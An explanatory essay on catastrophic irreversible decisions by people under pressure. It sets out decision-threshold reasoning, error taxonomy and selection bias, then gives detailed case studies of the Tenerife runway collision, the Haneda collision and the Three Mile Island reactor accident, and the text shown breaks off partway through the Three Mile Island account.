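# Catastrophic and irreversible errors made by human decision-makers under pressure

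## What makes a decision irreversible, and what these cases can show

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its main harm once it is carried out. Examples include firing a missile at an aircraft and amputating a limb. People often cite five disasters of the 1970s and 1980s as evidence of how badly such decisions can be handled under pressure. In 1977, on the island of Tenerife, the captain of a KLM jumbo jet began his take-off without clearance and struck a Pan Am jumbo jet still on the runway. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling of a reactor that was losing water, and part of the core melted. In 1983, a Soviet fighter pilot acting on orders from the ground shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace and which his commanders took for a spy plane. In 1986, operators at the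 Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine went ahead with a test on an unstable reactor, which exploded. In 1988, the captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes ordered his crew to fire on Iran Air Flight 655, a climbing airliner that they had reported as a diving fighter.

Many people assume that humans are better final judges than machines of actions that cannot be undone, and want a person to have the last word. Critics of that assumption point to these five disasters, in which trained people had the last word and the result was a catastrophe. How much the disasters prove depends on some definitions, one calculation and a problem with how people hear of such cases.

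### The point of no return

The definition of an irreversible decision refers to the main harm because almost every decision permanently uses up something, if only time. The National Academies' *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter on patient safety, mentions Willie King, a patient who had the wrong leg amputated. The hospital could correct its records and compensate him, but it could not restore his leg.

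The point of no return is the last moment at which a different action would still have prevented the disaster. For Willie King, it came just before the surgeon began to cut, when a look at the chart would have been enough. The point of no return can come seconds after the decision, as when a crew launches a missile, or much later. At Three Mile Island, the operators reduced the water flow and for some time could still have turned it back up, so their decision became irreversible only because they left it in place. People in the middle of an emergency seldom know where the point lies, and investigators work it out later from records that nobody had at the time.

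Doing nothing can also be irreversible, because a captain who holds his fire against a real attacker may lose his ship. "When in doubt, do nothing" is therefore a safe rule only where delay does little harm, as is usually the case for a pilot waiting to take off.

### False alarms, misses and the threshold for acting

A person deciding whether a threat is real can raise a false alarm, by acting against a threat that does not exist, or make a miss, by failing to act against one that does. Being readier to act leads to fewer misses but more false alarms, and being more reluctant has the opposite effect. Only better evidence, or a better reading of it, reduces both kinds of error.

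How ready to act someone should be depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Acting does harm only if there is no threat, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Holding back does harm only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Acting is the cheaper course when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which after rearrangement means:

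p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose that a warship's captain sees an unidentified aircraft approaching and wants only to minimise expected deaths. If he fires and it is an airliner, 200 passengers die. If he holds fire and it is an attacker, 50 of his crew die. He should fire only if the probability of an attack is above 200 / (200 + 50), or 80 per cent. If he puts that probability at 70 per cent, the expected loss is 0.3 × 200 = 60 lives from firing and 0.7 × 50 = 35 from holding fire. He should therefore hold fire, even though he thinks an attack is more likely than not. If an attacker would instead sink the ship and kill 300, the threshold drops to 200 / (200 + 300), or 40 per cent, and the same estimate of 70 per cent justifies firing.

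Medicine and computer science use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the classic medical version, under which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with C_M and H with C_F makes the two formulas identical. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle for software that classifies cases, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. In a cancer example from *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 20 per cent. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which covers the allocation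 of donor kidneys, a miss is half as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is two-thirds.

The formula does not supply p, and estimating it is often the harder part. An estimate should start from the base rate, which is how common something is before anyone considers the evidence about the particular case. Suppose that one in every hundred unidentified aircraft on such a course is hostile, and that the captain's evidence is ten times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a civil one. The odds start at 1 to 99, and the evidence raises them only to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent, so he should hold fire under either set of costs.

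The rule also has limits. It needs both kinds of harm on one scale, and people disagree about how to weigh a stranger's life against a shipmate's. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic version assumes the probability and value of the outcomes are independent, and that real decision-makers often depart from it. The rule also applies only when no further information is available. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) covers the case where a doctor can still order a test, and finds two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test in between. The middle range matters a great deal for an irreversible action, because a further check may be the last chance to find out that there is no threat. Time pressure removes the chance to make that check, or makes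 people believe it has gone.

A bad outcome, then, does not by itself show a bad decision. A captain with a threshold of 80 per cent who fires whenever a sound estimate is 85 per cent will still be wrong in 15 cases out of 100. A critic of his judgment has to show that he misread the evidence or set the threshold in the wrong place. The psychologist James Reason gives an example of a badly set threshold in his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. Designers of many warning systems accept false alarms on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry, and he notes that this principle can have catastrophic results in a military defence system.

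### Slips, mistakes, violations and the conditions behind them

Reason also supplied the vocabulary that most accident investigators now use, much of it in his book *Human Error* (1990). He counts it as an error when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to reach its goal, unless chance intervened. In an example that the Flight Safety Foundation repeats, someone struck in the street by falling space debris has missed their goal without making an error.

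A slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan. Reason's everyday example is switching on the kettle instead of the toaster. He calls the error a lapse when it is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to post a letter.

A mistake is a wrong plan, which the person may carry out perfectly. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes an operator who knew from experience that a tank took about half an hour to fill. The pipe into it was now wider, so the tank filled much faster. He ignored the high-level alarms because he was sure the tank could not be full so soon, and it overflowed. People often notice a slip because the result they expected does not appear, but a mistake is harder for them to notice because everything they do matches what they meant to do.

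A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason gives the example of muddy tracks across the grass of a city park, where people have left the path to reach the bus stop sooner. Violators rarely want harm, and sometimes the rule leaves them little choice. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But some couplings were so short that they could be connected only at the moment the wagons met and compressed the buffers, so shunters had to break the rule to join those wagons. Several shunters died every year. *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) traces errors to problems in handling information and violations to problems of motivation. More training on the instruments may help with an error, but it will do little about a rule that makes the job impossible.

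The last two terms describe where in an organisation a failure arises. An active failure is an error or violation by the people in direct control, with an immediate effect. A latent condition is a weakness in design, training or organisation that goes unnoticed until an active failure exposes it. One of HSE's cases involved both. A road tanker driver had almost finished filling his vehicle with flammable liquid when a nearby telephone began to ring. After about five minutes he closed the valves, answered it, came back and drove off with the hose still attached. About a tonne of liquid escaped. Driving off was the active failure. The latent condition was the lack of a device at the installation to guard against a tanker driving away while connected. The device had been missing on every earlier day too, but drivers had remembered the hose. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, holds that nearly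 all adverse events combine an active failure with latent conditions, though some dispute this.

### The selection problem

All five disasters are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often such decisions fail. An error rate requires a count of the failures and a count of all the occasions on which somebody faced the same kind of decision. Five failures in ten occasions would be a terrible record, but five in a hundred thousand might be better than any alternative. The second count is missing because hardly anyone opens an inquiry into captains who waited for clearance or air-defence officers who let a strange aircraft go. Reason quotes a description of reliability as "a dynamic non-event", meaning that people keep a system safe by constant small adjustments, and their successes rarely draw attention.

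Political scientists call this problem selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes checked the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics against cases chosen without regard to outcome. Her conclusions differed from the originals in all three.

A common statistic can lead to the same error. The sociologist Charles Perrow estimated, according to the National Academies, that 60 to 80 per cent of accidents involve human error, and HSE gives a figure of up to 80 per cent. These are shares of accidents, so they don't show how often people's decisions go wrong. Where people make nearly all the decisions, most accidents will involve human error whether people err once in a hundred decisions or once in a million. The figures also leave out accidents that people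 prevented, which HSE says many companies know of only as anecdotes.

The problem also arises within each case. An investigator who finds that operators broke a rule shortly before an explosion may too readily treat the breach as the cause. Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006) report in *Violations and migrations in health care* that violations are frequent and mostly of limited consequence for safety. If the operators broke the same rule on a hundred days without an accident, the breach alone does not explain the explosion.

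Choosing cases at random would not make so small a collection representative. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that very small random samples have serious problems. If one decision in ten thousand ends in catastrophe, five decisions drawn at random have about one chance in two thousand of including a catastrophe. Deliberately studying successes helps somewhat. Reason describes research on aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants with very few accidents, but the researchers picked those organisations for their good records, so the sample is biased towards success. Even a full count would depend on which cases were counted. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that the frame of comparison is crucial to judging the bias in any study. For the Vincennes, the frame might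 be every aircraft that American warships tracked in the Gulf, or only those that a crew believed to be attacking, and the two would give very different error rates.

Failures can still show how judgment fails. A single well-documented case can refute a universal claim, such as the claim that an experienced crew will not misread working instruments. Accidents also leave far better records than ordinary days do. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason observes that major accidents are rare but often come with a great deal of information about their causes, while minor excursions past safe limits are plentiful but come with almost none. Errors also recur in patterns. British studies of trains that passed signals at danger found that a very large proportion of the incidents occurred at a relatively small number of signals, which suggests that the position and visibility of those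 signals mattered more than the character of the drivers. When different people in different industries make similar errors under similar conditions, there is reason to suspect the conditions, although others may have faced them and coped.

Even this use of the cases is open to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. According to the National Academies, this bias also leads reviewers to pick out a single cause and overlook the rest. A reader who knows that the aircraft was an airliner will find the clues that pointed that way and wonder how anyone missed them. The crew had those clues mixed in with all the others and did not know which would matter.

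## Tenerife, 1977: a take-off without clearance

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on the runway of Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, in Spain's Canary Islands. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident. All 248 people aboard KLM Flight 4805 died, as did 335 of the 396 aboard Pan Am Flight 1736. Investigators used the cockpit voice recorders and the tower's tape to time most of what the crews and the controller said to a fraction of a second. They could only infer what the KLM crew were thinking, because none of the crew survived.

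### How two jumbo jets came to share a runway

Both crews were flying to Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria, when a bomb planted by separatists exploded in the airport terminal there. The authorities feared a second bomb and closed the airport. The Pan Am crew had enough fuel to circle for two more hours and asked to do so, but controllers diverted them to Los Rodeos, on the neighbouring island of Tenerife, with much of the other traffic.

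Los Rodeos was a regional airport with one runway and one main taxiway beside it. The diverted aircraft filled the parking area and blocked part of the taxiway, so departing crews had to taxi along the runway to the far end, turn round and take off in the opposite direction.

Las Palmas reopened in the afternoon. The Pan Am crew had kept their passengers on board and were ready to go, but the KLM aircraft blocked their way, and the gap beside it was a few metres too narrow to pass through. The KLM captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, had let his passengers off and then decided to refuel, which took about half an hour. He loaded 55,500 litres for a 25-minute flight. According to *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), investigators believed that he wanted to avoid a long wait for fuel at Las Palmas before the return to Amsterdam.

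He also had a legal deadline. Until December 1976 a Dutch captain could extend his crew's working day at his own discretion. A new law ended that, and a captain who exceeded the limit now risked a fine, prison or the loss of his licence. The new limit was so complicated to calculate that crews could not do it in the cockpit, and KLM urged them to telephone or radio the company. Veldhuyzen van Zanten called Amsterdam from Tenerife. The operations office told him that there would probably be no problem if he took off before a certain time, and that it would otherwise send a telex to Las Palmas. The FAA remarks that the law, which was meant to keep crews rested and alert, gave the captain a reason to hurry that day.

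The weather was another reason for the captain to hurry. Los Rodeos lies 633 metres above sea level, and what looks like fog there is often low cloud drifting across the field. Observers reported visibility of two to three kilometres 17 minutes before the collision, but only 300 metres five minutes before it. Shortly after the collision, visibility was back to one kilometre. If the cloud settled, the KLM crew would have to wait, and they might run out of legal duty hours.

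The controller sent the KLM aircraft down the runway first and told the Pan Am crew to follow and to leave by the third exit on the left. The crew were unsure whether he had said "first" or "third", so they asked again, and he counted it out for them. But the exits had no signs, and the third, C-3, required a turn of 148 degrees back towards the crowded parking area, then a second turn just as sharp. The US Air Line Pilots Association, in its human factors study, called the second turn a practical impossibility for a 747. The next exit, C-4, needed only gentle turns. The crew went past C-3 and were close to C-4 when the KLM aircraft hit them.

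### The last two minutes

At 17:04:58 the controller told both crews that the runway centreline lights were out of service. That raised the minimum visibility required for take-off, which for Pan Am became 800 metres. The tower had no ground radar, and the controller could not see either aircraft through the cloud.

About 40 seconds later the KLM aircraft was in position at the end of the runway. The first officer, Klaas Meurs, told the captain to wait because they had no clearance from air traffic control (ATC), so the captain had apparently begun to push the throttles forward. Veldhuyzen van Zanten answered that he knew, and told Meurs to ask. ATC gives a departing crew two separate permissions. The route clearance states the heading and height to fly after departure, and the take-off clearance allows the crew to start rolling.

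Meurs radioed at 17:05:44 that they were ready for take-off and waiting for their ATC clearance. The controller responded with only a route clearance, which did not give them permission to take off. It included the phrase "right turn after takeoff", so the captain heard the word he was waiting for.

Meurs began to read the route back at 17:06:09. Before he had finished, the captain released the brakes and said, "Let's go." Meurs ended his readback with "We are now at take-off," which is not a standard phrase. The controller thought the aircraft was waiting in take-off position. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower's tape together, hardly any of them understood that the aircraft was already moving.

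The controller replied "Okay" at 17:06:18, and about two seconds later added, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you." The Pan Am crew were worried by what they had heard, and at almost the same moment their first officer transmitted that they were still taxiing down the runway. The two transmissions interfered with each other because they were on the same frequency. The KLM crew heard "Okay" clearly, but a whistle lasting three or four seconds obscured the two messages that should have stopped the take-off.

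The frequency was clear by 17:06:25. The controller, who had been using Pan Am's usual call sign, "Clipper", this time addressed the crew as "Papa Alpha 1736" and asked them to report when they had left the runway. They said they would. The KLM flight engineer, Willem Schreuder, still understood the exchange, and at 17:06:32 he asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain did not catch the question, so Schreuder asked again, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes", and neither Schreuder nor the first officer objected.

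Five seconds later the Pan Am captain saw the KLM landing lights about 700 metres away. He opened the throttles to get off the runway, while Veldhuyzen van Zanten began to raise the nose. The two aircraft collided about 13 seconds after the KLM captain had answered Schreuder.

### The point of no return

The captain had nearly half a minute to reverse his decision. At 17:06:43, Meurs called out V1, the speed above which a crew can no longer stop before the end of the runway. The last chance to stop before hitting the Pan Am aircraft had come earlier, because that aircraft was much nearer than the runway's end.

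By a rough calculation, the captain's last chance to stop short of the Pan Am aircraft came a few seconds earlier. This assumes that V1 was about 70 metres a second and that the aircraft accelerated steadily from brake release. When he answered Schreuder, it would have been doing about 52 metres a second, a little under 1,000 metres from the Pan Am aircraft. If he had taken two seconds to react and then braked at 3 metres per second squared, he would have stopped in about 650 metres. On those figures, his last chance came roughly three seconds after he said "Oh, yes". On a slippery runway, with braking of only 2 metres per second squared, it would have come within a second of the answer.

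Schreuder's question therefore came barely in time. The captain did not hear it the first time, which used up about two of the remaining seconds, and a second challenge after his answer would probably have come too late. There was no time to call the tower. By then the only safe response to doubt was to close the throttles before asking questions.

Waiting would have done little harm by comparison. In the terms of the threshold formula, a false alarm meant an aborted take-off, hot brakes and perhaps a night in a hotel for the passengers, while a miss meant hundreds of deaths. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway would have justified stopping. The captain seems to have put that chance at zero, since nothing in the recording suggests that he weighed it and accepted it.

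### The dispute over blame

Spain led the investigation. The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, identifies four acts of the KLM captain as the fundamental cause. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when the Pan Am crew reported that they were on the runway, and assured his flight engineer that the Pan Am plane had left it. The report gives the duty-time limit, the drifting cloud and the simultaneous transmissions as possible explanations of how such an experienced pilot could make such a basic error. It also lists the "inadequate language" of the readback, Pan Am's missed exit and the congestion as contributing factors, but considers the missed exit not very relevant because the Pan Am crew never said that they had left the runway and twice said that they were on it.

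Time's *A chilling plane crash report* covered the release of the findings, which the Dutch aviation agency called very one-sided. In its formal comments, the Dutch side accepted that the captain had taken off too early, but said the cause was a misunderstanding between the KLM crew and the controller, for which the captain alone should not be blamed. A crew that had just said it was ready for take-off could take the controller's answer as permission for both the route and the take-off, and his "Okay" seemed to confirm it. The Pan Am crew's hurried interruption showed that they too had noticed the ambiguity. Sounds on the recording also suggested that a radio in the tower was playing a football match, which might have distracted the controllers. The runway would also have been clear if the Pan Am crew had turned off at C-3.

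The first version of the English translation stated that the captain did not interrupt the take-off "on learning that" Pan Am was still on the runway, which implies that he knew and carried on. The Spanish authorities changed this to "when Pan Am reported that they were still on the runway", which leaves open whether he heard the message through the whistle. The Spanish investigators judged that the whistle made the controller's words less clear but still intelligible. However, they were listening for those words on a tape, while the captain was steering an accelerating aircraft towards a bank of cloud.

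The Dutch account explains the start of the take-off better than it explains the next 20 seconds. A captain who meant to break the rule is unlikely to have had his first officer request a clearance half a minute earlier, so starting the take-off looks more like a mistake than a violation. But the radio was free of interference when the controller asked the Pan Am crew to report the runway clear, and another crew member in the KLM cockpit drew the right conclusion from the exchange. When he raised it, the captain took it as a question and dismissed it. KLM eventually accepted responsibility and compensated the victims' families.

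His colleagues' silence has become the standard example of an authority gradient, a difference in rank or standing that makes juniors reluctant to challenge a senior. Veldhuyzen van Zanten was KLM's chief instructor on the 747 and had appeared in its advertisements, while Meurs had flown the type for only 95 hours. In a passage that the FAA quotes, the investigators suggest that the captain's "great prestige" may have kept both men from objecting further. Other evidence suggests a weaker gradient. Meurs had corrected the captain less than a minute before, and the captain had accepted the correction. Schreuder asked his question twice, and had logged about 5,000 more flying hours than the captain. Jan Bartelski, a KLM captain who knew Veldhuyzen van Zanten, remembered a friendly, studious man who insisted that first officers call him "Jaap". Schreuder may also simply have believed the confident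 "yes" he got in reply. The recording is consistent with a steep gradient, but also with a mild one and very little time to object.

### Weick's explanation

The best-known account of why such able people failed is *The Vulnerable System*, a 1990 article by the American organisational psychologist Karl Weick. The diversion had interrupted the crews' and controllers' routines, and Weick argued that the stress of this interruption narrowed their attention and made them fall back on what they had learned first or practised most. Coordination in the cockpit also weakened, so three people who should have checked one another acted more like individuals. Small misunderstandings that the system would normally have absorbed could then combine.

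Weick argued that under pressure at Tenerife, Captain Veldhuyzen van Zanten behaved as he did in training. His oldest habits, on this account, came from the flight simulator, where he had spent much of his time as an instructor. In a simulator there is no separate controller, so the instructor gives permission himself and decides when the exercise begins.

The transcript supports some of this. The captain first moved the throttles before he had any clearance, as one would expect from a man used to starting when he was ready. His taxiing was also unusual for an expert. He asked the tower whether to leave the runway at the first exit, although he had been told to go to the end, and later asked Meurs about the fourth exit. The investigators wrote that he seemed a little inattentive to what the others said.

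But the captain's words "No, I know that. Go ahead, ask" count against a simple lapse into habit. He knew he lacked a clearance, told the first officer to ask for it, and moved when he thought it had come. If he had been acting purely from simulator practice, he would not have noticed that it was missing. A weaker form of Weick's idea survives. The captain may have remembered that he needed permission but no longer distinguished between the two kinds, because they seldom came separately in the simulator. That is plausible, but no recording could confirm it, because an ordinary misunderstanding, made easier by the controller's use of the word "takeoff", would have sounded the same. The claim about coordination is also only partly right, since two of the three men spoke up and one of them was correct about the aircraft ahead. The evidence that stress narrows attention comes from experiments,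 and Tenerife is better read as an illustration of that effect than as proof of it.

### New words and a new kind of training

The Spanish investigators recommended exact compliance with clearances, standard and unequivocal language, and the removal of the word "take-off" from route clearances. In line with the last recommendation, international practice is now to say "take-off" only when a controller gives or cancels permission to take off and when the pilot reads that message back, and to say "departure" at all other times. Under this rule Meurs would have reported that he was ready for departure, the controller would have given him a right turn after departure, and the captain would not have heard the word that he seems to have acted on. If Meurs had still said "We are now at take-off", the controller would have known at once that something was wrong.

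Airlines also began training crews in crew resource management (CRM), which teaches captains to invite doubts and listen to them, and junior crew members to state a concern plainly and repeat it if nobody responds. Tenerife was one of the accidents that led to this training. In another, in December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was occupied with a landing-gear fault and did not act on his crew's remarks about the fuel. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began the first full airline course in 1981.

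The evidence that CRM training changes attitudes and behaviour is stronger than the evidence that it prevents accidents. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published evaluations in 2001 and found that trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved more as the instructors wanted, but could not establish that the training had made flying safer. Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled a smaller set of evaluations in 2008 and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, but they too had little data on accidents.

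Accidents are too rare to show quickly whether the training prevents them. An airline that operates 500,000 flights a year and has one serious accident per million flights should expect five in a decade, or two or three if training halves the risk. But even if its risk had not changed, it would have two or fewer in about one decade out of eight, by luck. Comparing the 1970s with later decades does not help much either, because engines, navigation and cockpit warnings improved over the same period. Supporters often cite United Flight 232, whose crew lost nearly all their flight controls in 1989 but reached the runway at Sioux City with the help of an off-duty pilot. More than 180 people survived, and the captain, Al Haynes, gave CRM much of the credit. But supporters chose this case for its outcome, just as critics of human judgment chose Tenerife. The evaluations do establish that trained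 crews speak up more, and Schreuder's question shows why that could matter.

### Haneda, 2024

On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 hit a Coast Guard aircraft standing on the runway while landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport. All 379 people on the airliner escaped. The Coast Guard aircraft was carrying earthquake relief supplies, and five of the six people aboard died. Japan's Transport Safety Board published an interim report in December 2024.

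The controller had told the Coast Guard crew that they were "number one", meaning first in the queue to depart, and should taxi to a holding point short of the runway. The crew read the instruction back correctly, but the captain believed that he had permission to enter the runway. He entered it and waited there for about 40 seconds. The controller did not notice, even though a warning appeared on a screen in the tower, and the airliner's pilots did not see the small aircraft in the dark until just before they struck it.

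At Haneda, as at Tenerife, a pilot with an urgent reason to leave took a harmless phrase for the permission he was expecting. Unlike at Tenerife, no captain overruled a doubtful colleague, and nobody used the word "take-off" loosely. The readback, aviation's main defence against such errors, did not catch this one. It can reveal that a pilot has misheard an instruction, but a pilot who hears the words correctly and misunderstands them will still repeat them correctly.

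## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators cut back the emergency cooling

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. An automatic emergency system started to pump in more. The operators believed that the reactor had too much water, so they turned the pumps down, and about half of the core melted. They had most of two hours to change their minds, compared with less than half a minute for the KLM captain at Tenerife.

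Two official inquiries reconstructed the accident. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and it reported in October 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, hired the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin to run a separate inquiry, and he reported in January 1980.

### How the reactor stays cool

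Unit 2 was a pressurised water reactor. In this design, water circulates through the core and carries heat to the steam generators, where it flows through thousands of thin tubes. A separate supply of water, called feedwater, boils on the outside of the tubes, and the steam drives the turbine. The water passing through the core reaches about 315°C but must stay liquid, because steam removes heat from the fuel far less well. Operators therefore keep it at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which raises its boiling point to more than 340°C.

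Cooling has to continue after the reactor shuts down because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at about 6 per cent of full power in the first moments and about 1 per cent two hours later. In a reactor of this size, 1 per cent is still nearly 30 megawatts.

The pressurizer, a tall tank connected by a pipe to the first circuit, controls the circuit's pressure. It holds water in the lower part and steam above. Heaters boil some of the water to raise the pressure, and a spray condenses some of the steam to lower it. The steam also compresses when the water in the circuit expands, which limits the rise in pressure. Operators say the plant has "gone solid" when water fills the whole tank. Water hardly compresses, so a small rise in temperature can then cause a jump in pressure large enough to damage pipes or valves.

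Instructors had taught the operators to avoid this, and the plant's rules forbade it except during special pressure tests. The four men on duty had also served in the US Navy's nuclear programme, which taught the same lesson. The reactor vessel had no water level gauge, so plant staff also relied on the one in the pressurizer. According to the NRC, they assumed that a high enough level there meant that water covered the core.

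### The first six minutes

At about 4 a.m. the pumps supplying feedwater to the steam generators stopped. Staff had been trying to clear a blockage in a water filter, and the work had probably disrupted the air-operated valves around it. The turbine shut down automatically. Less heat was leaving the first circuit, so its pressure rose, and within seconds a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let out steam. Eight seconds into the accident the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Up to this point the plant was working as designed.

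The relief valve should have closed after about 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light showed only whether the valve's opening mechanism was receiving power, so it went out when the command to open ended, whether or not the valve had closed. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had added the light after an incident a year earlier, when the valve opened during testing and the control room had no indicator for it.

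The emergency feedwater pumps started as designed, but closed valves blocked their water from reaching the steam generators. Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six potential human, design and mechanical failures, the first being that both emergency feedwater lines were "valved out of service". Somebody had probably left the valves shut after a test two days before the accident. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed. The crew found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The Kemeny Commission judged that this delay did not much affect the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

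Meanwhile the pressure kept falling. After about two minutes it was low enough to start the high-pressure injection pumps, which are part of the emergency core cooling system. Two of them began pushing about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the circuit. The level in the pressurizer went on rising. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the control room operators, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He told the Commission he had believed that "we were soon going to have a solid system". The crew also began to drain water from the circuit through a pipe meant for removing surplus water.

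The Commission estimated that some 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the circuit's capacity, escaped through the valve and the drain in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. At their original rate, the two pumps could have replaced water three times as fast as it escaped. After the operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute, the pumps fell short of the average loss by more than 220 gallons a minute.

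### Why the level rose while water was escaping

The leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so the steam cushion escaped first and water from the rest of the circuit rose to replace it. For the first few minutes, more water was also entering the circuit than leaving it, and the water was expanding because the steam generators had boiled dry and were no longer removing its heat.

Then the water in the circuit began to boil. Water at a little over 300°C stays liquid at 150 atmospheres but boils at about 90, and the pressure had dropped to roughly that level five and a half minutes into the accident. At that pressure, a litre of water turns into about 14 litres of steam. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and the pipes near it and pushed liquid water up into the pressurizer. The gauge showed the pressurizer's level correctly, but the circuit as a whole was losing water, and the operators had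 no gauge that measured the total.

The operators did have gauges for pressure and temperature, and could have worked out that the water was turning to steam by comparing the readings with a table of boiling points. But no single display combined the two, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the trivial ones. Craig Faust, the other control room operator, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." At one stage the alarm printer was running more than two hours late.

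The crew were guarding against overfilling the pressurizer, which was the lesser danger. Suppose that overfilling it would have cost 10 million dollars in repairs and lost output. Cleaning up Unit 2 cost about 1 billion. If the threshold formula treats too much injection as the false alarm and an uncovered core as the miss, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 1,000), or about 1 per cent. On those figures, the crew should have left the pumps running unless they were at least 99 per cent sure that the circuit was not losing water. According to the Commission, they did not realize for more than four hours that the core could be uncovered, so they could not weigh that risk against the risk of overfilling.

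### The two hours that followed

The relief valve discharged into a drain tank. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building, the thick concrete structure around the reactor. A few minutes later a safety disc on the drain tank burst. Each event pointed to a leak. The drain tank's instruments were behind the main panel, where the operators could not see them from their usual positions.

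The temperature of the pipe below the relief valve was a more direct sign. One emergency procedure listed a reading of 200°F (93°C) as evidence of an open valve, and recorded data show that the pipe reached 285°F (141°C). William Zewe, the shift supervisor, knew the reading was high. But the relief valve or one beside it had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was always hot, and he assumed it was still cooling after the valve's brief opening. Another procedure required the crew to close a backup valve, called the block valve, whenever the pipe went above 130°F (54°C). Staff had been running the plant above that temperature with the block valve open. This had done no visible harm before, but on the morning of the accident it made a real leak look normal.

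By 5:14 the large pumps that circulated the cooling water were shaking badly because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The crew turned off two to avoid wrecking them, then turned off the other two at 5:41. Until then the mixture had still cooled the core. Once the pumps stopped, the steam rose and the water settled, and within about 15 minutes the water level had probably dropped below the top of the fuel.

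Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor who had just arrived, looked at the pressure and the pipe temperature and suspected that the relief valve was leaking. An operator closed the block valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began. This stopped the leak, but the crew did not restore full injection for almost another hour. By then the fuel's metal casing had become so hot that it reacted with steam, which released hydrogen and more heat.

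Until about 6 a.m., some two hours after the valve stuck, the operators could probably have prevented serious damage to the core by closing one valve or turning up two pumps. Injecting water at the full rate at 6:22 might still have limited the damage. According to later reconstructions, the largest movement of molten fuel came at about 7:45, when about 20 tonnes ran to the bottom of the vessel.

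Haste can explain why Frederick cut back the injection less than five minutes into the accident, with alarms sounding all round him, but not why the crew kept to that decision until dawn. They had time to think and could consult more senior people by telephone, but they interpreted each new sign to fit the diagnosis they already had. Mehler had much the same readings and no diagnosis to defend. His success is one case, and he had two hours of accumulated evidence, but it suggests that a fresh observer can help more than extra time for the people already involved.

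### Warnings that never reached the crew

Eighteen months earlier, operators at another plant had made the same error. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure fell, the level in the pressurizer rose, and the crew stopped the high-pressure injection. After about 20 minutes they realised that the relief valve was stuck open, and they closed the block valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, so its fuel gave off much less heat afterwards, and the reactor was not damaged.

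Joseph Kelly, an engineer whom Babcock & Wilcox had sent to investigate the event, wrote to colleagues on 1 November 1977 to propose clearer instructions on when operators could stop injection. He got one reply, from someone who disagreed. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned in February 1978 that if the same thing happened at full power in a reactor with well-used fuel, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would be uncovered. He proposed an instruction in a second memo.

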